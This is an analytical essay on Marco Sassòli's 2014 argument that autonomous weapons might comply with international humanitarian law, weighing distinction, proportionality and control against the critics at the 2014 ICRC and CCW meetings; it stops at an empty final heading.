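# Marco Sassòli on whether autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law

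## Sassòli, the rules of targeting and the debate of 2014

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, asked in 2014 whether weapons that select and attack targets on their own could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in it. *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli, 2014) argues that such weapons might lead to better respect for the law if they can one day perceive the information they need to comply with it and apply the law to that information, and if people can ensure that the weapons will not do anything their creators did not want.

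Sassòli came to the question after working from 1985 to 1997 for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists victims of war and promotes respect for IHL. According to his University of Geneva staff profile, *Professor Marco Sassòli*, he was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, led its delegations in Jordan and Syria, and served as protection coordinator for the former Yugoslavia. He has held his Geneva chair since 2004.

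In the opening pages of the article, Sassòli writes that he had met so many violations by human beings in real wars, and never one by a robot, that "my first feeling is not skepticism, but hope for better respect of IHL". The remark is worth very little as evidence about robots, as he more or less admits. There were no such robots in the wars he witnessed, and he concedes in a footnote that words like "atrocity" do not fit a machine. But the remark does show that he measures the machine against soldiers as he knew them, who get tired and frightened and sometimes break the rules on purpose.

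### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In 2014 there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The wording that has lasted best appears in a report by Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) described weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He noted that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both endorsed this definition, but they disagreed about what should follow from it.

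The ICRC still uses nearly the same words. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds an account of how the strike comes about. After a person switches the weapon on, a sensor reading (heat, movement, weight, a radar signal) that matches a general "target profile" sets off the attack, so the person does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. This excludes drones that only navigate by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a human has already picked, and software that only advises a commander.

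By this measure autonomous weapons have existed for a long time, since the ICRC counts landmines, some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, and the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Sassòli had more advanced weapons in mind. He started from an earlier ICRC description of weapons that can learn, or adapt how they function, as their surroundings change. Sensors would identify legitimate targets and "hopefully" also the civilians nearby, a processor would choose a response, and the weapon would carry it out, all in an open and unpredictable environment. He wrote that no weapon could do this in 2014, but he reported agreement that one could exist within twenty years.

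A landmine meets the broad definition but senses only pressure, so Sassòli's hope that autonomous weapons could improve respect for the law is not a defence of landmines. The record of the systems now in service is also little evidence of whether he was right, because they are mostly used in settings that require very little perception. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and under human supervision. The ICRC also reports that these constraints are loosening.

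Much of the debate uses a different vocabulary, which describes where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Heyns explains that with a remotely piloted drone, a human "in the loop" decides whether to fire. A human "on the loop" monitors the weapon and can override it. With a fully autonomous weapon, humans are "out of the loop", but they remain in what he calls the "wider loop" because somebody programs the weapon's goals and decides to activate it.

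Sassòli finds these labels "not very helpful". Human intervention is a matter of degree, he argues, and people will always be involved, at least in producing and programming the weapon. Heyns himself gives the best example. A supervisor may have the power to override a machine but be unable to use it effectively, because the machine acts within nanoseconds on information the supervisor cannot access. Such a supervisor is nominally on the loop but in practice out of it. Sassòli is right that the label settles nothing here, but he dismisses it a little quickly, because whether somebody can actually stop an attack in time has legal consequences. IHL requires that attacks be stopped if they prove unlawful, and the ICRC counts real-time supervision among the measures armed forces already use to make compliance easier.

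### The rules the weapon would have to follow

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it accepts the core of the rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice.

Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they directly participate in hostilities, and on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Combatants may not be attacked once they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A machine-gunner may fire on soldiers who run from a burning armoured car towards their own lines, but not on the soldier who kneels beside it with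 his hands up or the farmer who has stopped to help him. A warship or a radar is military by its nature, but a school or a bridge becomes a military objective only through how an army uses it or intends to use it, which depends on context and can change within hours. The ICRC thinks generalised target profiles are badly suited to such objects and that using them to attack people is even more difficult.

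IHL does not forbid every attack on a lawful target that may also kill civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids those in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Shelling a brigade headquarters may be lawful even though the blast will probably kill someone in the house next door, but destroying a full apartment block to stop one sniper on its roof almost certainly is not. Writers often shorten the test to whether civilian harm outweighs military advantage, as Harvard Law School's 2012 news item *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots* does. The treaty's word, "excessive", leaves the attacker more room, and the treaty gives no scale for weighing lives against military advantage. The law judges a commander by the harm and advantage he could expect beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself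 prove a violation, and a reckless order can still be unlawful if few civilians die.

Precautions in attack put the other two rules into practice. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful. For example, a battery commander who plans to shell a warehouse might send up a drone to check that it still holds rockets, wait until the market across the street has closed, and hold fire if a bus pulls up outside. "Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, so the duty grows with the attacker's equipment, and an army with a drone overhead must check more than one with only binoculars.

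Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A navy that wants to buy a torpedo that homes in on engine noise, for example, must first find out whether the torpedo can distinguish a frigate from a ferry. States conduct these weapons reviews themselves. Heyns, in a passage reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook, called the process "internal introspection, not external inspection". It rests on good faith, and no state has to disclose the result. The United States is not a party to the treaty but has run formal reviews since 1947. Autonomous weapons are also difficult to review in practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting that March, noted that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems, so it was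 unclear how a reviewer could test one adequately.

Autonomy changes the point at which these rules are applied. A gunner applies distinction to the person in his sights, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon must, on the ICRC's reading, judge beforehand every strike it could make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That is possible only if the weapon is tightly restricted. Sassòli's conditions suggest that part of the checking can instead happen at the moment of the strike, within limits that humans have set, if the machine perceives enough and can apply the law to what it perceives.

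### From the call for a ban to the Geneva meetings

The public dispute was less than two years old when Sassòli joined it. The ICRC had raised concerns in 2011, but the argument intensified on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring designers of such weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013 Heyns's report called for national moratoria. He presented it on 30 May to the UN Human Rights Council, where twenty states responded.

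Diplomats then acted faster than usual. On 15 November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, agreed to spend four days discussing autonomous weapons the following May. They decide by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, counted 44 states that spoke publicly on the issue for the first time during 2013. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking the ban, and her report remains one of the most detailed records of the May meeting.

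Before the diplomats met, the ICRC brought 13 independent experts and government experts from 21 states to Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014. The United States, Russia, China and Israel took part. Sassòli spoke on whether autonomous weapons can respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Heyns also spoke, as did Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, two roboticists on opposite sides of the question.

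The CCW meeting ran from 13 to 16 May. UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance and called the meeting the first step by states to examine the weapons, although the Human Rights Council had debated them the year before. Five states asked for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Wareham noted that no state argued vigorously for the weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their desirability.

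The programme of the CCW (2014) lists Sassòli as the last of three speakers on IHL on the afternoon of 14 May, with a talk on the advantages and problems of autonomous weapons compared with others. The other speakers, Nils Melzer and Matthew Waxman, also held that existing law could deal with these weapons. Some participants questioned this shared view. Pakistan remarked on the panel's "unanimous view" that the weapons were not inherently illegal and called it highly debatable to apply existing law to "a killing machine" in the same way as to an ordinary weapon. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that some legal experts disagreed, and the ICRC observed that the presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns".

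Sassòli had described predictability as imperative, and France asked him the most awkward question, which was what "predictable" means and how far autonomous weapons are predictable. A day earlier, France had told the same meeting that autonomy implies, among other things, actions nobody can predict. Under that definition, a weapon that met Sassòli's condition would not be autonomous, so his argument would not be about autonomous weapons. He can avoid this problem by adopting the broader definition, under which a weapon is autonomous because it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, however predictably it does so. But he would then have to explain how a machine can adapt to events nobody planned for and still do only what its makers wanted.

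The article, on pages 308 to 340 of volume 90 of *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College, is the fullest statement of his position in these years. He wrote it before the May meeting, which he mentions as still to come and as possibly leading to a new protocol to the CCW. In the abstract, Sassòli adds to his conditions a list of matters that still need settling, such as the accountability of those who produce and program the weapons and the parameters for comparing a machine's performance with a human's. He took the subject up again in his 2019 treatise on IHL.

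His own three-page summary of the March talk, which the ICRC published in November 2014, is blunter and in some ways more useful. It divides the conditions into two technical assumptions and a legal premise. The technical assumptions are that people can keep artificial intelligence under control and that it is "not technically impossible" to build robots as able as the average soldier to make distinctions. The average soldier is a lower standard than a reader of the abstract might suppose. The legal premise is that the law of targeting requires an objective assessment of facts, not subjective value judgements. If that premise is wrong, a machine could satisfy both technical assumptions and still be unable to comply with the law.

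Wareham's account of Sassòli's May talk needs more care, since she worked from notes and was campaigning for the other side. She reports him saying that one can assume computers will one day tell civilians from combatants, but in the March summary he says only that he "cannot exclude" machines with the necessary perception. She also reports him claiming that autonomous weapons would be better at evaluating military advantage. In his own summary, as the ICRC printed it, he expects military advantage to be the hardest part of proportionality for a machine to assess, because it changes constantly with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting. He may have put it differently in May, but his own text is the more reliable source on this point.

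## Why he thinks autonomy could improve compliance

Sassòli's hope that robots might respect the law of war better than people do rests on a short argument. It joins the two technical assumptions and the legal premise of his March 2014 ICRC summary to a conclusion:

1. People can keep an autonomous weapon, even one that learns, from doing anything its makers do not want, so they can always predict what it will do.
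2. It is not technically impossible to build a weapon that tells lawful from unlawful targets as well as the average soldier does.
3. Targeting law calls for an objective assessment of facts.
4. So an attack by an autonomous weapon would have many advantages over one that people carry out directly.

The premises alone do not support the conclusion. They would show only that a machine could comply with the law as well as the average soldier. To argue that it could do better, Sassòli adds a list of human weaknesses that machines lack. He also assumes, without listing it as a premise, that the people who build and program the weapon want it to obey the law. The argument needs this assumption because a weapon that does only what its makers want will be no more lawful than they are.

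### Keeping the machine under control

Sassòli insists on predictability for a legal reason. In his view, IHL binds only humans, so people must remain responsible for what a machine does, and he thinks they cannot be if they were unable to predict its behaviour. If makers cannot rule out unwanted behaviour in a weapon that learns, he assumes they can at least limit its autonomy in that respect.

Wareham's notes of the May meeting record no reply to France's question about what "predictable" means, but Sassòli's ICRC summary suggests one. The people who plan an attack may be far from it in time and place, he writes, as long as they define the parameters for the robot's attacks, make sure it complies with them, and give it the information it needs to apply them. On this reading, the planners must know that whatever the weapon hits will fall within the parameters, but they don't have to know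 in advance which truck it will hit. That would also explain how a weapon can adapt to events and still do only what its makers wanted. The British speakers at the ICRC meeting similarly said that an autonomous system's overall activity would be predictable, though its individual actions might not be.

How much this helps depends on the parameter. A weapon can keep to a limit on time or area even if it misidentifies everything it detects, because enforcing the limit takes only a clock and a position fix. A ban on attacking anyone who has surrendered is harder to keep to, because the weapon must be able to recognise a surrender. For limits of that sort, the premise about control holds only if the premise about perception does.

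The engineers at the ICRC meeting gave further reasons for doubt. Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire explained that all safety-critical software in aircraft always gives the same output for the same input. Many of the better techniques for classifying objects, planning and choosing between plans do not, and some use random processes. In 2014 regulators had no way to certify them for a function such as weapons release. Heyns added that even a computer that does nothing at random can surprise its users, because nobody can foresee all its interactions with a complex environment. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said the enemy would soon learn how the weapon picks its targets and trick it into striking the wrong ones. According to Wareham, he also warned at the CCW in May that nobody knows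 what will happen when different autonomous devices meet.

Heather Roff, speaking for Sharkey's committee at the CCW, made the strongest claim. She said that the behaviour of autonomous systems is probabilistic by definition, so it is unpredictable, and effective control is impossible. But probabilistic behaviour does not by itself rule out effective control. Artillery shells scatter too, and gunners can plan around the scatter because they have measured it. Sharkey's point about the enemy is much harder to answer. Testers can reproduce only the conditions they thought of, and an opponent has every reason to create others.

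Sassòli told the CCW that every weapon can malfunction. In the article he concedes that there may be technical failures, then turns to the experience of drivers and traffic policemen for comparison. He expects states, out of self-interest, to protect their weapons against enemy tampering. He also wants a weapon to indicate when it cannot carry out an attack, so that a human can do it instead. Israel suggested a similar fallback in May. The safeguard is sensible, but it works only if the weapon can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The comparison with ordinary malfunctions also leaves out a difference of scale, because a soldier who misreads a scene makes one mistake, while a software fault is present in every copy of the weapon until somebody finds it.

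### As able as the average soldier

Sassòli calls perception the main challenge but says he "cannot exclude" a solution. This claim is so weak that it is nearly impossible to refute, and it therefore gives little reason to expect success. To that extent, the ICRC's remark at the CCW about "many assumptions and unknowns" is fair, although Sassòli had labelled his assumptions as such.

Sharkey argued against the premise in his summary for the ICRC. He wrote that automatic recognition worked on targets such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea, but was unreliable in moderately cluttered scenes. Telling combatants from civilians, or from people who are *hors de combat*, was considerably harder. He expected sensors and vision software to improve in the long run, but thought that a method for deciding whether a target is legitimate was "not even in the pipeline". A camera may show that a man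 is carrying a rifle, but not whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats.

Ansell's account of how a robot forms a belief shows why such errors add up. The software might assign a 90% probability to an object being a blue car, then combine many such classifications into a picture of the situation. If a weapon's software assigns a 90% probability to an object being a rifle and 90% to the man holding it taking aim, and the two errors are independent, the probability that both classifications are right is only 81%. Human soldiers also reason from uncertain clues, but they draw on more kinds of evidence than the automated targeting systems of 2014, which, one speaker said, might rely on only one or two, such as video and sound. Another speaker pointed out that machines can detect some things people cannot, including infrared light.

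Sharkey's table of skills listed perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively as human strengths, but machines have improved enormously at both since 2014, so his assessment of that year's technology is a poor guide to the technology of 2026. His point about deception holds up better, because an enemy can study even a good recognition system for ways to fool it. General progress in AI does not settle whether Sassòli's premise is true. Settling it would require records of how often weapons in service strike the wrong target, in what surroundings and against what countermeasures, along with the same records for soldiers on comparable missions. Sassòli himself says that somebody must first fix the parameters for comparing the two. Until that happens, nobody can measure whether a weapon is "as able as the average soldier".

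Not everyone would accept the average soldier as the standard. Heyns told the ICRC meeting that in practice people would hold machines to significantly higher standards than humans, as the law already does with medical specialists, and several other participants agreed. One speaker went further and argued that a weapon is unlawful unless its compliance can be guaranteed in all circumstances, which nobody could guarantee of a soldier. Sassòli's two technical premises are also in tension. He requires a machine to be always predictable but to see only as well as the average soldier, and a weapon with average perception will sometimes hit things its makers did not want it to hit.

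More worryingly, a speaker in the session on military robotics said it was already possible in 2014 to build a weapon that selects and attacks targets fully autonomously, provided the user accepted a high rate of failures and accidents. An army could therefore field such weapons long before Sassòli's premises come true.

### What the machine would do better

The first advantages Sassòli lists are that a robot cannot hate or fear, does not get hungry or tired, and has no survival instinct. He adds that "[r]obots do not rape," a phrase he takes from Heyns's 2013 report. He argues that only human beings can deliberately choose to break rules they were told to follow.

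A robot's lack of a survival instinct probably matters most for targeting. People often kill to avoid being killed. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming too fast has seconds to decide whether to shoot. If he waits to find out whether the driver is a bomber or has bad brakes, he may die. A robot could wait until it had established that the target and the attack were lawful, and if it waited too long, the army might lose only a machine.

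Several participants in the ICRC meeting replied that remotely operated weapons under direct human control could bring many of the same gains. A drone operator on a distant base is not afraid of dying at the checkpoint either, so distance alone would provide a large part of the benefit that Sassòli credits to autonomy. The case for autonomy therefore has to rest on problems that distance does not solve, such as fatigue, anger and wilful disobedience, and there are documented abuses involving drones under direct human control.

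Speed is a better reason to think autonomy could improve compliance. Sassòli argues that robots can sense more at once and process it faster, and that as weapons become quicker and more complex, people may be unable to keep up. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman connect speed to the protection of civilians. The shorter the time between identifying a target and striking it, they point out, the smaller the chance that the target has moved or that civilians have come close. Their example is Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. NATO turned to the United States for surveillance drones and then armed ones. People flew those drones by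 remote control. The example therefore supports quicker targeting, but it does not show that a machine had to make the decision to strike.

Sassòli's most original argument is that it is easier to expect, and to ensure, that a designer in a "peaceful workplace" will follow IHL than that a soldier in battle will. A designer has time to consult a lawyer, run a test and correct a mistake. But she also has to write rules for situations she has never seen, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School who favours a ban, told the ICRC meeting that no programmer can anticipate them all. There is also a legal problem, because most of IHL applies only during armed conflict, and the programming may happen years before one begins. To address this, Sassòli proposes that IHL should cover everything a state does with the aim of producing effects in an armed conflict. In any case, he argues, once the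 fighting starts, a state that uses a weapon programmed to ignore the law has failed to take all feasible precautions. He also thinks that having to program the weapons could bring a side benefit by making states clarify rules they have so far left vague.

Roff's other objection concerns the designer's good faith. At the CCW she disputed the claim that autonomous weapons would make war crimes such as rape less likely, because rape is often state policy. Belarus raised a similar worry, imagining a state that programs its weapons to kill every adult in an enemy country. A machine that never disobeys would commit none of the crimes that soldiers commit against orders, but it would also never refuse a criminal order, as some soldiers do. Wareham records no reply from Sassòli. His argument about feasible precautions would make using such a weapon unlawful, but that is unlikely to deter a government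 that has adopted atrocity as policy. The advantages he describes hold for armies that are trying to obey the law, and a machine's lack of emotion may be no advantage when an army is not.

### Arkin's version of the argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had been making a similar case for years. He and Sharkey had argued about it since at least 2010, and did so again at the CCW on 13 May 2014, the day before Sassòli spoke. Arkin wrote for the ICRC that "simply being human" is the weakest point in the kill chain. He shares Sassòli's points about self-preservation, emotion and speed, and adds a few of his own. Under stress, people tend to bend new information to fit what they already believe, a failing often blamed for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thinks robots need not share it. Robots serving beside soldiers might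 also deter violations by recording and reporting them.

Arkin draws a stronger moral conclusion than Sassòli does. He argues that if robots can outperform soldiers in respecting IHL, there may be a moral imperative to use them. But he cautions that this will happen "not soon and not easily". His laboratory had only a proof of concept, tested in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". He wanted a moratorium in the meantime, followed by gradual introduction in narrow situations, with the robots working alongside soldiers. Sassòli cites Arkin for one plea for such weapons, which he calls "powerful, but not always entirely convincing".

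Sharkey dismissed Arkin's prospect as a "dream" and foresaw large-scale investment and mass proliferation rather than a single careful country using the weapons in limited circumstances. He would rather combine what people and computers each do well. He describes five levels of human control and accepts the two in which a human chooses the target, with or without a list from the computer. He might accept a third, in which the program picks the target and a human has enough time to consider it before approving. He rejects any level that gives the human only a short time to veto an attack, or no part in it. Asaro's reply to the humanitarian argument applies to Sassòli as much as to Arkin. He said the argument's defenders must show that the benefit is likely, not just possible, given that only a handful of countries have formal weapons reviews.

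### The limits he would set for now

In the ICRC summary, Sassòli wrote that "for the time being" it may be wise to limit autonomous weapons to situations that need no proportionality assessment and in which the enemy consists of declared hostile forces in a high-intensity conflict. Even there, the weapon must be able to sense who has surrendered or is otherwise *hors de combat* before anyone deploys it. He guessed that use against insurgents, who are often hard to tell from civilians, was still some time away.

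Even an attack on a column of tanks crossing an empty desert can require a weapon to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, because crews climb out of burning tanks. The setting would otherwise seem to fall within what Sassòli permitted, and it is close to the one in which Sharkey conceded that recognition worked. But Sharkey thought machines were far from recognising such people, and Arkin listed the same task among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve. With the technology of 2014, then, Sassòli's permission covered very little, at least for attacks in which people could be targeted. The United Kingdom suggested at the CCW that a weapon might be usable where no civilians are present, under a high level of human oversight. This addresses only part of Sassòli's concern, because the law also protects surrendering soldiers.

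Sassòli's limits on these weapons are advice to states that already want to comply. Participants in the ICRC meeting doubted that anyone could enforce such restrictions, particularly on non-state armed groups, and one warned of "mission creep", in which an army uses a weapon built for a narrow setting in a wider one.

### The lawyers who thought existing law was enough

Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, had answered Human Rights Watch within months of its call for a ban. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, accused the organization of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons that somebody uses unlawfully. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. Schmitt pursued the subject with Jeffrey Thurnher, an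 American military lawyer, in *Out of the Loop* (2013). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) still uses this idea to answer the charge that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, arguing that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves.

Anderson and Waxman reach much the same conclusion from history. They argue that armies have been automating weapons in small steps since at least the Second World War, and that the law of war and the duty of weapons review already cover every step. They find it "remarkable" that Human Rights Watch declares compliance impossible however advanced AI becomes. They had made a similar case with Daniel Reisner in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), which appeared in the same volume of *International Law Studies* as Sassòli's article and called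 proposals to prohibit the weapons as such "misguided". At the CCW, Waxman added that a pre-emptive ban might itself be morally harmful if the weapons would have reduced the risk to civilians.

Sassòli agrees with much of Anderson and Waxman's legal position. He wrote that most objections of principle either fail when autonomous weapons are compared with the alternatives or rest on a misunderstanding of IHL. But he also hopes that autonomous weapons could improve on soldiers, and this depends more on the technology than Anderson and Waxman's position does. A missile-defence system that could not tell a soldier from a civilian can still be lawful at sea, where it meets only missiles. Anderson and Waxman could defend such a system without expecting any machine to match a soldier's judgement. They acknowledged in 2017 that weapons able to assess whether someone is a civilian did not exist and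 that research towards them was still theoretical. Sassòli's hope would require such weapons to exist one day.

He also asks more of states than Waxman, who wanted them to be more open and to share good practice in weapons reviews. Sassòli wants every state that uses the weapons to settle how it interprets the existing rules when a machine carries out the attack, and to agree on this with other states. They would have to decide, for instance, whether IHL binds the programmer in peacetime and whose performance a machine has to match. He has good reason to ask, since a programmer cannot turn a rule into software while governments still disagree about what it requires. But this condition makes his confidence in existing law more qualified than Anderson and Waxman's, and governments that read the rules differently may find it nearly as hard to agree on an interpretation as on a new treaty.

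## How a machine would apply distinction, proportionality and precautions

In his 2014 summary for the ICRC, Sassòli concedes that machines cannot make subjective value judgements. His case therefore depends on the legal premise that targeting law requires only an objective assessment of facts.

### Whether targeting law calls for value judgements

Sassòli acknowledges that several authors and military manuals describe targeting decisions as subjective. He asks whether they are describing how commanders actually decide, which he regards as an "unfortunate reality", or prescribing how commanders ought to decide. Only a prescription would count against his position. Two officers who read the same file on a bridge may disagree about bombing it, but this doesn't show that the law calls for subjective decisions, just as uneven sentencing doesn't show that judges ought to be inconsistent.

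A standard can be objective in the modest sense that it does not depend on the temperament of the person applying it. Lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available, and that test is objective in this sense. But a reasonable commander must still judge how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a bridge, and facts about the bridge cannot settle that. A machine could apply the test without making value judgements only if the facts alone settled the answer or somebody supplied the values in advance.

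Sassòli's proposal on proportionality suggests the second route. He would like states to agree on a formula, with indicators of what should and should not count, for human operators as well as machines. The formula would still contain value judgements, but governments would make them when they set the weights, and the weapon would only have to calculate. Read this way, his position is easier to defend than the bare claim that targeting law is a matter of fact. But he also says that each attack needs its own assessment, and he admits, though only in parentheses, that modelling the "infinite variety of possible situations" may be an insurmountable difficulty for the makers of genuinely autonomous weapons.

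Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy takes up Sassòli's 2014 article more directly than any other recent scholar. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) credits Sassòli with first suggesting that AI might force states to clarify the law, but notes that Sassòli did not specify which parts or how. Vestner tries to answer both questions. He argues that software needs thresholds, so an army that uses it will have to put numbers on notions such as doubt, feasibility and excessive harm. It might decide that 80% certainty is enough to treat a person as a lawful target. He expects statistical certainty to replace the reasonable commander as the standard, and the new habits to spread to decisions that people make without AI.

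This is mainly a forecast about how armies will behave, while Sassòli's premise concerns what the law requires. An army that programs in 80% has not shown that the number is lawful. Vestner also observes that states may prefer to keep the law vague because that gives them more freedom to act. If so, the agreement Sassòli wants will be hard to get.

### Distinction

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. He contrasts knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives with knowing whether the object ahead is a launcher or a lorry. He divides the duty into four tasks: a person or machine must gather information, assess its reliability, classify the object in law, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one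 that was classified.

His example of a modest division of labour is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area to detect radar signals. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load a library of their signals. The weapon then dives on a radar whose signal matches one in the library. This is close to what Sassòli describes, with humans setting the parameters and the machine applying them. It works for distinction because the signal the weapon detects is very nearly the feature that makes the target lawful.

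Other targets offer no such signal. A weapon that has learned what artillery looks like uses appearance as a proxy for legal status, and Sari points out that its reliability then depends on how closely the two match. The match is much worse for people. *Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm, even combined with data on clothing, gestures and location, would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for himself but loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the other side, and a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

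The thief's purpose is a fact, so the example does not refute Sassòli's claim that the legal questions are factual. It does show that there are factual questions a sensor cannot answer. A human guard might not know the man's purpose either, but he could shout at him or recognise him from the village.

Surrender poses a similar problem, and Sassòli insists that a weapon must be able to sense it even in a battle between regular armies. The law prescribes no single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A cautious program could hold fire in either case. It would have more difficulty distinguishing a soldier who is laying down his rifle from one who is about to shoulder it, because the two movements may look alike in sensor data.

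Vestner is more hopeful. He cites trials in recognising people who surrender, and he thinks raised hands or discarded weapons can be assessed objectively. For the wounded, he uses a test from Sassòli's 2019 treatise, under which a person is protected if he needs medical care and commits no hostile act. The test is clearer than an appeal to common sense, but a machine still has to determine whether a man lying motionless behind a wall is unconscious or taking aim.

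A programmer would also need to know how much certainty to require before the weapon fires, and governments disagree. Sari reports that Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a misidentification would do. If that is right, even a weapon that only has to tell targets from non-targets needs some way to measure military advantage.

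Sassòli similarly concluded that an autonomous weapon needs constant updates on military advantage to apply proportionality. It also needs them to identify military objectives, because military advantage is part of the definition of a military objective.

### Proportionality when the plan changes

Sassòli can imagine a robot that gathers the information needed to estimate the danger to civilians and, if states adopt objective formulas, even evaluates that danger. He expects military advantage to be the harder side of the proportionality test because it depends on the commander's plans and on events that may be far from the target.

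In a hypothetical case, a commander plans to assault a town at dawn. At two in the morning she releases a weapon to circle over the valley behind the town for six hours and destroy the enemy's bridge-laying vehicles, which could bring reinforcements across the river. Her staff value the destruction of one vehicle at 10 and program the weapon not to strike if the expected civilian harm scores more than half the military value. At four she cancels the assault and sends her brigade north. The vehicles are still military objectives, but destroying one now gains her little, and the staff would value it at 2. At five the weapon finds one parked beside a farmhouse where three people are asleep, and scores the expected harm to them at 4. That is below the limit of 5 based on the original value, but above the limit of 1 that the new value would set.

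A weapon that has not received the update compares 4 with the old limit of 5 and fires, while one that has received it compares 4 with the new limit of 1 and does not fire. Both have detected the vehicle, the house and the people equally well. The numbers and the halfway rule are made up for this example, and there is no agreed numerical formula to replace them.

Sassòli concludes that even a perfectly programmed machine could not be left to apply the proportionality rule on its own, except where it can expect no civilian harm or clearly negligible harm. He calls this "the most serious IHL argument" against weapons that stay fully autonomous over considerable periods, and thinks it counts against even the theoretical possibility of deploying them. The length of the mission matters a great deal because plans may change several times while a munition circles for an afternoon, but seldom change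 during the half-minute in which a ship's gun shoots at incoming missiles.

His remedy requires constant updates, so the weapon would rely heavily on communications links. The ICRC recorded in 2014 that armies wanted autonomy partly to reduce that reliance. If the enemy jams the signal at half past three, the weapon in the example will go on using the value it received at launch. Its makers could design it to stop firing whenever the updates stop, but the enemy could then disarm it with a jammer.

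The update also has to include somebody's judgement of what the target is now worth, so half of the weighing would stay with people even though the machine did the final comparison. Vestner describes one attempt to automate more of it, a 2022 model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that gives numerical weights to civilian harm and to kinds of military advantage such as ground gained or disruption of the enemy, adds probabilities, and compares the results. The model can do the comparison once somebody has supplied the weights, but the weights are what people disagree about. Noel Sharkey has long objected that no metric exists for this balance. Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on the law of war whom Vestner quotes, compared military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges and called weighing them "an art, not science".

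Governments would have to agree on what to weigh before they could agree on how much weight to give it. Eleven states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, hold that military advantage must be judged from the attack as a whole rather than from its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars may count together if they serve to break one air-defence system, but it would judge unconnected strikes one by one. A program allowed to add the strikes together could approve some that it would otherwise have to refuse.

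Estimating civilian harm is probably also harder than Sassòli allowed. Armies already use software to estimate how many people near a target an attack may kill or injure, which supports his optimism. But the ICRC also counts indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, with no fixed limit of time or distance. For example, a strike on a transformer may stop the pumps that supply a hospital across town, and sensors aimed at the transformer will not detect the hospital.

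### Precautions

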